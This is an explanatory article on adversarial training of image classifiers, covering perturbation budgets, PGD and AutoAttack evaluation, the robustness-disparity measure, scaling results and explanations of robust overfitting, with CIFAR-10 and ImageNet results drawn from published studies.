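# Fixed and adaptive perturbation budgets in adversarial training

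## What is a perturbation budget, and what does adversarial training do with it?

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool by training it on inputs that an attack has altered to raise its error. The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how far the attack may alter each input. Researchers usually use the same ε for every network, training example and stage of training, but some let it vary. Most of the evidence on whether varying ε helps comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list.

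Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it misclassify them. They always found one, for every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of the answers right. Adversarial changes with less than a tenth of that noise's standard deviation left none right.

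### What 8/255 means for a pixel

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Images in CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most experiments on this subject, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains 3,072 numbers. Programs usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one brightness level becomes 1/255. A perturbation δ is then a list of 3,072 changes. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number, and ε is the maximum allowed.

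The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any value in the list. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the most common choice for CIFAR-10, a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Every other value in the image may also change by up to 8 levels at the same time, which is about 3% of the full range.

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, use an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, or about 0.5. An attack could use all of that on one value and move it by half the full range. An attack that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. An ε therefore means little without its norm. Most work on training budgets uses ℓ∞.

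Changes this small can matter because they add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a model that multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m and an attack changes every input by ε in the harmful direction, the output moves by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. With 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size, the attack moves the output about 55 times (roughly the square root of 3,072) as far as typical random changes do. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

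### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that problem. For a training set of n images, their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

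Here x_i is an image, y_i its correct label, f_θ the network with weights θ, and ℓ the loss. The inner maximization finds the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization finds the weights that minimize the loss under those changes. The budget ε is called fixed because it is the same for every image and does not change as θ is trained. Standard adversarial training uses this objective with a fixed ε.

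Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximate attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss, the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),y\big)\Big)$$

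The attack starts from a random perturbation within the budget. It computes the gradient, which gives for each input number the direction that would raise the loss. It keeps only the sign, moves every number by the step size α, and then applies the projection Π, which pulls back anything that has left the permitted region. Take three colour values on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, partway through an attack:

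| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 200 | 4 |
| Change so far | +7 | −3 | −4 |
| Sign of gradient | + | + | − |
| Change after the step | +9 | −1 | −6 |
| Change after projection | +8 | −1 | −4 |
| New colour value | 108 | 199 | 0 |

The change to the first value exceeds the budget, so the projection trims it from +9 to +8. The change to the second needs no trimming. The change to the third would go below the colour scale, since 4 − 6 is −2, which is not a valid colour value.

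Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with 7 steps of 2/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) write in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that ten steps have since become common practice, and that such a training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by up to 20 levels, enough to cross the whole permitted interval from −8 to +8.

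During training, PGD attacks a batch of images, the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions, and PGD then attacks the next batch using the updated network. This works because the attack searches for the worst-case change. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an early version on handwritten digits, using the one-step attack and training on a mix of clean and attacked images. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random changes of ±ε instead, the error rate was still 86.2%.

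### What a loss of 1.5 means

The loss in these experiments is normally cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. On a ten-class task, a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30.

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 0.11 | 2.2 |
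| 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |

Loss and misclassification are only loosely related. A loss below 0.69 means the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the answer must be right. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 means some other class has a higher probability than the correct one, so the answer must be wrong. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong. At a loss of 1.5, for example, the correct class has a probability of 0.22, so the answer is right if the other nine classes share the rest evenly and wrong if one of them has 0.4.

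These values matter because an attack can stop at a target loss instead of using its whole perturbation budget. In *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) stop altering a training image once its loss reaches a chosen level, ρ, which they most often set to 1.5.

### Budget, steps, strength and test budget

Researchers sometimes call an attack "stronger" because it has a larger budget ε, which expands the region it may search, and sometimes because it takes more steps within that region. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% natural accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images). With the test budget held at 8/255, its accuracy fell from 56.1% under the one-step attack to 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

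Extra steps soon stop helping, though. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 iterations and found that the loss levelled off after a few, except when the steps were extremely small, and those runs gave no better final results. They concluded that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

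A more direct measure of an attack's strength is the adversarial loss, the network's loss on the attacked image, which depends on the network as much as on the attack. Mądry and colleagues ran the same PGD attack, at the same ε, against normally trained and adversarially trained networks, and the final loss was much lower on the adversarially trained ones. So an attack with ε = 8/255 can be severe for one network and mild for another, and its strength can change during a single training run even though ε stays fixed.

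The test budget is separate from the training budget and describes the attacker that the finished network should withstand. It therefore depends on the expected threat or, in research, on the benchmark. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses an ℓ∞ test budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. The training budget is a setting of the training procedure, like the learning rate, and the trainer may choose whatever value gives the best result at the test budget. Yu and colleagues, for example, allowed perturbations of up to 20/255 in training but tested at 8/255. One can also test a single network at many budgets, as Mądry and colleagues did with a network they had trained at 8/255.

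The best training budget for a test budget of 8/255 has to be found by experiment. The min-max objective gives a reason to make the two budgets equal, because the network then trains against exactly the attacks it will face. That reason would be enough if training solved the min-max problem exactly and the solution carried over to new images. In practice, the attack is approximate, the network has limited capacity, and robustness on training images carries over only in part.

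### Why AutoAttack is stricter than PGD

Researchers estimate robust accuracy by measuring a network's accuracy on attacked test images. The estimate can be too high but not too low, because an attack such as PGD may miss a permitted change that would fool the network. A better attack misses fewer of these changes, so it gives a lower estimate that is closer to the true value.

Croce and Hein traced two common failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, and ordinary computer precision can round it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though an adversarial example may be nearby. A defence can cause this just by scaling up the scores from which the network computes its probabilities, which does not make the network more robust.

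Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy
- the same self-adjusting PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
- Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients

An image counts as correctly classified only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components this way. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 model had 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under all four.

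For models without such tricks, the gap is smaller and depends on the version of PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues run PGD for 40 steps on a loss that compares the correct class's score with that of its closest rival. They report that this gives a robust accuracy only about 1 point above AutoAttack's, with much less computation. With cross-entropy PGD, the gap is about 4 or 5 points. A gain of a point or two under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that a training method improves robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench.

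### The usual CIFAR-10 experiment

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Two families of network are common in this research, ResNets and WideResNets. ResNet-18 is a small network with 18 layers and about 11 million parameters, and many papers use a close variant called PreAct ResNet-18. WideResNets come in many sizes, so they are useful for studying model capacity (how complex a function a network can fit). WideResNet-34-10 (WRN-34-10) has 34 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design, and about 46 million parameters. Width affects the number of parameters more than depth does. In Bartoldson and colleagues' list, tripling the width of a 28-layer network from 4 to 12 raises the parameter count from 6 million to 53 million, while nearly tripling the depth at width 4 raises it only to 20 million.

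Training runs for a set number of epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment of the weights, usually starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at two points late in training. Rice and colleagues train for 200 epochs with drops at 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, their replication of Mądry and colleagues' experiment reached 56.8% robust accuracy under PGD. By the end it had fallen to 48.6%, a decline called robust overfitting. Papers therefore often report results for two networks from the same run: the best checkpoint, saved when robust accuracy on validation images peaked, and the last checkpoint, saved at the end of training. Rice and colleagues showed that holding out 1,000 training images is enough to pick a near-optimal checkpoint without using the test set.

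The table below shows approximate results for standard adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 in both training and testing. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is the source for the first two rows and tested with 10-step PGD. The other rows come from Yu and colleagues, who used 20 steps.

| Network and checkpoint | Natural accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
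|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, best (Pang and colleagues) | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| WRN-34-10, best (Pang and colleagues) | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| PreAct ResNet-18, best (Yu and colleagues) | 82.02 | 52.59 | 48.23 |
| PreAct ResNet-18, last (Yu and colleagues) | 83.89 | 45.28 | 42.88 |

Small differences from this baseline are hard to attribute to the budget, because unrelated settings can produce larger ones. When Pang and colleagues changed only the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.0001 to 0.0005, the PGD accuracy of WRN-34-10 rose from 49.45% to 56.60%. A comparison between budgets is informative only if all other training settings stay the same.

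*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for the same two networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the setting is still current. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, covers 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at this budget. The most robust, a WideResNet with 94 layers and a width of 16, reaches 93.6% natural accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% with the help of 300 million synthetic training images. Yu and colleagues' budget experiments use small networks and only the original CIFAR-10 images, so their AutoAttack figures are near 50%, far below these results.

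## Does one budget suit networks of different sizes?

An attack's severity at a given ε depends partly on the size of the network. Mądry and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They started with a small network, with 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units after that, and repeatedly doubled its size. They trained each version on clean images, on images from the one-step attack, and on PGD images. The budget was 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, or about 76/255, which is feasible because the digits are almost entirely black and white. They also compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 8/255.

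The smallest networks could learn the task from clean images, but with PGD training they ended up predicting the same class for every image.

This collapse makes sense given the training objective. An attack can't change the output of a network that ignores its input. If such a network gives all ten classes the same probability, its loss is 2.30 on every image, at every ε. A network that is too small to get its average adversarial loss below 2.30 by using the image therefore gets its lowest loss by ignoring the image.

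Mądry and colleagues explain the need for capacity geometrically. In ordinary training, the network has to separate points. Under an ℓ∞ attack, each point becomes a box that extends ε in every direction, and the whole box has to be on the correct side of the boundary. A straight line that separates the points may cut through some of the boxes, so the boundary has to bend around them, which a small network may be unable to do even if it can separate the points.

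With the attack held fixed, adversarial loss after training fell as the networks grew. Yu and colleagues report a similar difference at a much larger budget, 40/255, where training collapses for PreAct ResNet-18 but WideResNet-34-10 still learns normally. The range of usable budgets therefore depends on network size. Both of these networks train without trouble at 8/255, so this doesn't make that budget a bad choice for either.

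### Measuring how fast accuracy falls

Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed budget causes a second problem even when training works. In their view, a small increase in the attack budget should cost a robust network little accuracy. They measure the cost with the degree of robustness disparity:

$$RD=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{A_0-A_i}{\varepsilon_i}$$

A₀ is the network's natural accuracy, A_i is its accuracy at test budget ε_i, and n is the number of test budgets. When ε is measured in units of 1/255, RD is the average number of accuracy points lost per unit of budget.

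*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports AutoAttack results at two test budgets for a WideResNet-34-10 trained at 8/255. The network's natural accuracy is 84.62%, and its robust accuracy is 78.58% at 2/255 and 55.27% at 8/255.

- At 2/255, it loses 84.62 − 78.58 = 6.04 points, or 3.02 per 255th.
- At 8/255, it loses 84.62 − 55.27 = 29.35 points, or 3.67 per 255th.
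- RD is the average of 3.02 and 3.67, which is 3.34.

Yu and colleagues applied this measure to 34-layer WideResNets trained at 8/255, with widths from 1 to 7, and found that RD increased with width. They concluded that a fixed budget is too weak for the larger networks, and that the training attack should get stronger as capacity grows. When they set the attack's strength by the loss it causes, RD stayed about the same for widths 1, 3, 5 and 7.

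### A low disparity can mean a bad network

A network that labels every image "frog" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10's test images at every test budget. Its RD is therefore 0, the best possible score for a network whose accuracy never rises under attack. The collapsed networks of Mądry and colleagues would also get this score.

RD can also rank two useful networks the wrong way round. Huang and colleagues trained a second WideResNet-34-10 with an extra loss term, which pulls its internal representations towards those of a diffusion model (a kind of image generator). The second network is more accurate at all three budgets, but its RD is slightly higher:

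| | Baseline | With the extra loss term |
|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy (%) | 84.62 | 89.18 |
| AutoAttack at 2/255 (%) | 78.58 | 83.55 |
| AutoAttack at 8/255 (%) | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| RD (points per 255th) | 3.34 | 3.37 |

The difference in RD is tiny, but at 8/255 alone the gap between natural and robust accuracy grows from 29.35 to 31.47 points. The gap grows because natural accuracy rises more than robust accuracy does, and a wider gap makes RD worse.

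The choice of test budgets also affects the score. If both networks fell to 0% accuracy at some very large budget, that budget's term in the formula would be natural accuracy divided by ε, so the network with better natural accuracy would get the worse score.

RD also doesn't include natural accuracy lost through adversarial training, because A₀ comes from the adversarially trained network. This loss is often large. Bunzel compared RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust models' natural accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average.

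Yu and colleagues list a formal definition and a quantitative evaluation of robustness disparity as future work. Until there is a better measure, I would read RD only alongside the accuracies used to calculate it.

### Do larger networks have a larger gap?

Other baselines trained at 8/255 don't show the pattern that Yu and colleagues describe. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, ran standard adversarial training on PreAct ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 for 200 epochs each:

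| Network and checkpoint | Natural accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18, best | 81.61 | 47.51 | 34.10 |
| WideResNet-34-10, best | 86.38 | 51.94 | 34.44 |
| PreAct ResNet-18, last | 84.67 | 42.31 | 42.36 |
| WideResNet-34-10, last | 87.04 | 45.87 | 41.17 |

WideResNet-34-10 has about four times as many parameters as ResNet-18, but their gaps between natural and robust accuracy differ by only 0.34 points at the best checkpoints. At the last checkpoints, the larger network's gap is slightly smaller. The gaps from Pang and colleagues in the previous section are also close, at 34.01 points for ResNet-18 and 33.88 for WideResNet-34-10. In both studies, the larger network's natural and robust accuracy were each about 4 points higher at the same budget.

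Several differences between the comparisons could explain the conflict, including the range of network sizes. A WideResNet's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, so WideResNet-34-1 has about half a million parameters, against 11 million for ResNet-18. A network that small probably struggles to fit the attacked images. Its natural accuracy is then low, so it has less accuracy to lose under attack. The gap between natural and robust accuracy could grow as networks become large enough to fit these images, then level off before they reach the size of ResNet-18.

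The choice of checkpoint may also matter. Yu and colleagues saw robust overfitting in WideResNet-34-7 but not in WideResNet-34-1. They introduce the problem of disparity with a PreAct ResNet-18 whose 84% natural and 46% robust accuracy match the end of training, not the best checkpoint. If their width comparison also used final networks, part of the extra disparity in the wide ones comes from overfitting. Wang and colleagues tested TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. In their results, the larger network has the smaller gap at the best checkpoint (31.47 points against 32.36) but the larger gap at the last (39.27 against 36.49).

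Finally, Yu and colleagues average over several test budgets, while the gaps in the table are for 8/255 only. Two networks can have the same gap at 8/255 and different gaps at 4/255.

Vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, provide a cleaner test of size. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained two ViTs on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with 50 million synthetic images. The larger model, ViT-L/2, has roughly three times as many parameters as ViT-B/2.

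| Network | Epochs | Natural accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 | 23.04 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 | 22.58 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 | 22.40 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 | 20.79 |

When both networks train for 2,000 epochs, the larger network's gap is about half a point smaller. Tripling the small network's training time reduces the gap slightly more than tripling its size. Both effects are much smaller than the difference of more than 11 points between these gaps and those of Wang and colleagues' networks, which were trained without synthetic data.

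### How robust accuracy grows with size, data and compute

Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects systematically, with ε fixed at 8/255. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas that predict a network's loss on test data. For perfect synthetic images, their main formula is

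$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Worse synthetic images change B and raise E, so a larger network cannot fully make up for poor data.

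The formula also gives the best way to divide a given amount of compute between network size and data. With good synthetic data, ten times the compute should go into a network about 3 times as large and a dataset about 3.3 times as large. With the worst images tested, a simpler fit gives a network about 5.4 times as large and a dataset only 1.9 times as large.

By this standard, the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its dataset. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.69%. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of that size on more images and reached 71.59%. A larger network is therefore not necessarily more robust at a fixed ε if the compute it needs means training on fewer images.

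The study's most robust network, WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% natural accuracy, a gap of 19.97 points compared with 34 for the small-scale baselines. With further scaling, the fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or an estimated 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the study's training runs and assumes WideResNets and current training methods. Better architectures or algorithms could reduce the computation needed.

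### How people do on the same images

To find out why the curves level off, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack and showed them to three people, who got about 64% right on average. If people also got the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit.

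The agreement is striking, but the human figure is rough because it comes from only three people, all members of the research team. The attack also targeted the network, so the result doesn't show how well people would do against changes designed to fool them.

Some of the images no longer matched their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

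A ceiling on robust accuracy limits how far it makes sense to reduce robustness disparity, the gap between natural and robust accuracy. Yu and colleagues hold that the two should be very close in a fully robust network. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey has 99.5% natural accuracy. If no classifier can exceed about 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, a network with that natural accuracy would still have a gap of at least about 9 points, and could narrow it only by doing worse on clean images.

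Even if a network matched human accuracy at one budget, it might not sort images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. On images built to set it against another network, each network predicted individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority view of other people predicted those choices at least 85% of the time.

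### The best recent results and their training budgets

On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 comes within about a third of a point of the most robust network in Bunzel's survey, and its natural accuracy is about 2 points higher. The table below adds recent results from Huang and colleagues and from Reznik and colleagues. The Swin-L figures come from a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, so they are uncertain by a point or more.

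| Network | Dataset | Training budget | Natural accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| ViT-B/2 (Huang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 95.13 | 72.03 |
| Swin-L (Reznik and colleagues) | ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B (Huang and colleagues) | ImageNet | 4/255 | 76.30 | 56.42 |

Reznik and colleagues studied four ImageNet networks, all trained at 4/255, and the gap is smaller in the larger ones. It falls from 28.8 points for ResNet-101, with 44.5 million parameters, to 17.4 for Swin-L, with 196.5 million. Yu and colleagues found the opposite, but size is not the only difference between these networks. ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips, that add variety).

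In every row of the table, the training budget equals the benchmark's test budget. These results show that a single ε can produce strong networks of very different sizes, but not that it is the best ε for each size. To find out, someone would have to train networks of each size at several budgets, test them all at 8/255, and see whether the best training budget rises with size. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws can't be used to answer this, because all of their runs used an ε of 8/255.

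## Does a fixed budget cause robustness to fall late in training?

Long runs of standard adversarial training usually end in robust overfitting. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points while natural accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6%, so testing only on clean images would have missed the problem. Measuring robust accuracy on training images would miss it too. Wang and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 whose robust accuracy on training images had passed 80% by epoch 200, while its robust accuracy on test images had fallen to about 46%. By epoch 1,000, its robust accuracy on training images was 94.67%.

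Rice and colleagues saw the same fall on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet:

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust accuracy (%) | At the end (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
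| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The final ImageNet figure is rough, because accuracy swung widely between epochs.

The usual remedies for overfitting didn't help much. With PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, stopping early gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Full-length training gave 51.2% with cutout (which blanks out part of each image), 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels), and 44.8% with the best weight decay setting. Wider networks were more robust but still lost accuracy late in training. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images clearly beat early stopping alone, reaching 59.8%.

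### The argument that the attacks become too weak

Before leading the work on strength-adaptive training, Yu attributed this decline to the fixed budget. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* that an attack at 8/255 raises the loss less and less as the network becomes more robust, so many attacked images are easy for the network late in training. They argue that further training on these images adds no robustness and eventually reduces it.

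One study trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 0 to 10/255 and tested each network at its own training budget. Robust overfitting appeared only at the larger budgets. At small budgets, nearly all the attacked training images had low losses, while at large budgets many had low losses and many had high ones.

These observations don't show that weak attacks do harm. The min-max objective trains the model to have a low loss on attacked training images, so attacks also stop succeeding when training works. At small budgets, almost every attacked image is easy, yet there was no overfitting. Yu and colleagues reply that a low loss is harmful only when the attack is supposed to be strong, but they have no separate measure of when an attack is too weak for its budget.

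### Removing easy and hard images

A better test is to remove the easy images, which Yu and colleagues did with the budget fixed at 8/255. In one set of runs, they left out low-loss attacked images from the start of training. In another, they removed high-loss images just before overfitting would begin, for example at epoch 100.

Removing the low-loss images ended the overfitting, while removing the high-loss images left it almost unchanged. The results were the same on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with an ℓ2 budget, and with WideResNet-34-10. Yu and colleagues then separated images that were already easy before the learning rate dropped from those that became easy afterwards, and found that the latter caused most of the decline.

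This is good evidence that training on low-loss images is part of the problem, but it doesn't show that the fixed budget is the cause. Leaving an image out whenever its loss is low also stops the network from fitting that image any more closely. That should prevent overfitting if the network memorises its training images, whether or not the attack is too weak.

### Making easy images harder

Leaving images out shrinks the training set, so Yu and colleagues looked for a way to keep them. Their method, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), treats images above a threshold as usual and raises the loss of those below it. They set the threshold to 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and to 4.0 for CIFAR-100. They tried two ways of raising the loss:

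- Loss scaling multiplies a low loss until it equals the threshold. A loss of 0.3 gets multiplied by 5, which also makes its gradient five times as large.
- Weight perturbation temporarily moves the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss on the easy images, then computes the training update from there. It doesn't guarantee that each image reaches the threshold.

Neither changes ε. The table shows their results for PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, along with those of an older method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the weights using all the images.

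| Method | PGD, best (%) | PGD, last (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |
| AWP | 55.54 | 54.64 | 49.94 | 49.69 |

Loss scaling appears to prevent overfitting completely when robustness is measured with PGD, but under AutoAttack the network is far less robust than one from standard training, even one taken at the end of an overfitted run. Yu and colleagues attribute this to attacks that exploit the scale of the network's scores, and say that they built this version only to test the cause of overfitting. The test is ambiguous because, as they point out, scaling the loss is the same as using a larger learning rate for the easy images, and its effect could therefore come from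 the learning rate.

Weight perturbation still improves robustness when measured with AutoAttack. But adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which doesn't target easy images, prevents the late drop in robustness about as well as the version that does. Targeting easy images adds only 0.6 to 0.8 points of AutoAttack accuracy.

The threshold needs tuning too. Raising it towards 1.5 reduced the overfitting and improved robustness, but values above 1.5 lowered robustness and could make training collapse.

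### Learning-rate decay as the cause

Wang and colleagues attribute the late fall in robustness to the drop in the learning rate. They describe adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which lowers the loss by changing the weights, and an attacker, which raises it by changing the images. When they kept the learning rate at 0.1 throughout, robust accuracy levelled off and overfitting never appeared. Overfitting began as soon as they lowered the rate, whichever epoch they chose, and larger drops made it worse.

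Their explanation relies on non-robust features, patterns that help predict a class but that a small perturbation can add or remove. Suppose an attack adds faint cat patterns to a training photo of a dog, and the network answers "cat". While the learning rate is high, the network can't fit the photo closely enough to correct this. When the rate drops, it learns to answer "dog", but it also learns to treat some cat patterns as evidence for a dog. An attacker can then add more of those patterns to a test photo of a cat and get the answer "dog".

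In one of several tests, Wang and colleagues collected attacked training images that fooled the network at epoch 60 and showed them to later versions of it. The later versions got less than 25% of these images right if the learning rate had not dropped, but most of them right if it had, so the network had learned to fit them after the drop.

The theory also predicts that if the attack often made the model mistake training dogs for cats before the learning rate dropped, the model should more often mistake test cats for dogs afterward. Wang and colleagues found this reversed pattern across pairs of classes. It grew stronger after the learning rate dropped and was almost absent when the rate stayed constant. This is better evidence for the theory than the timing of the decline, because overfitting in general wouldn't predict errors in that direction.

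On SVHN, however, Rice and colleagues saw overfitting before any drop in the learning rate. They suggest that their starting rate of 0.01, instead of the usual 0.1, was already low enough for overfitting to begin. If so, overfitting depends on the learning rate being low, whether or not it drops suddenly. Gradual schedules also ended in overfitting, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Raising the budget after the drop

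If a lower learning rate gives the trainer an advantage, a larger budget might restore the balance. Wang and colleagues trained at 8/255 until the learning rate dropped, then continued at a larger budget. They also tried keeping the budget at 8/255 and lowering the learning rate by less. The table compares the two approaches for PreAct ResNet-18, with all tests at 8/255. These networks use weight averaging, so the tested weights are a running average of those from training.

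| Budget after the drop | Learning rate divided by | Natural, best (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 10 | 83.50 | 49.89 | 43.83 | 6.06 |
| 10/255 | 10 | 80.66 | 50.89 | 46.13 | 4.76 |
| 12/255 | 10 | 78.17 | 50.99 | 47.66 | 3.33 |
| 14/255 | 10 | 73.92 | 50.28 | 48.53 | 1.75 |
| 16/255 | 10 | 69.51 | 49.58 | 48.53 | 1.05 |
| 8/255 | 4 | 83.05 | 50.38 | 46.95 | 3.43 |
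| 8/255 | 1.5 | 81.90 | 50.81 | 50.58 | 0.23 |
| 8/255 | 1.3 | 81.17 | 50.80 | 50.75 | 0.05 |

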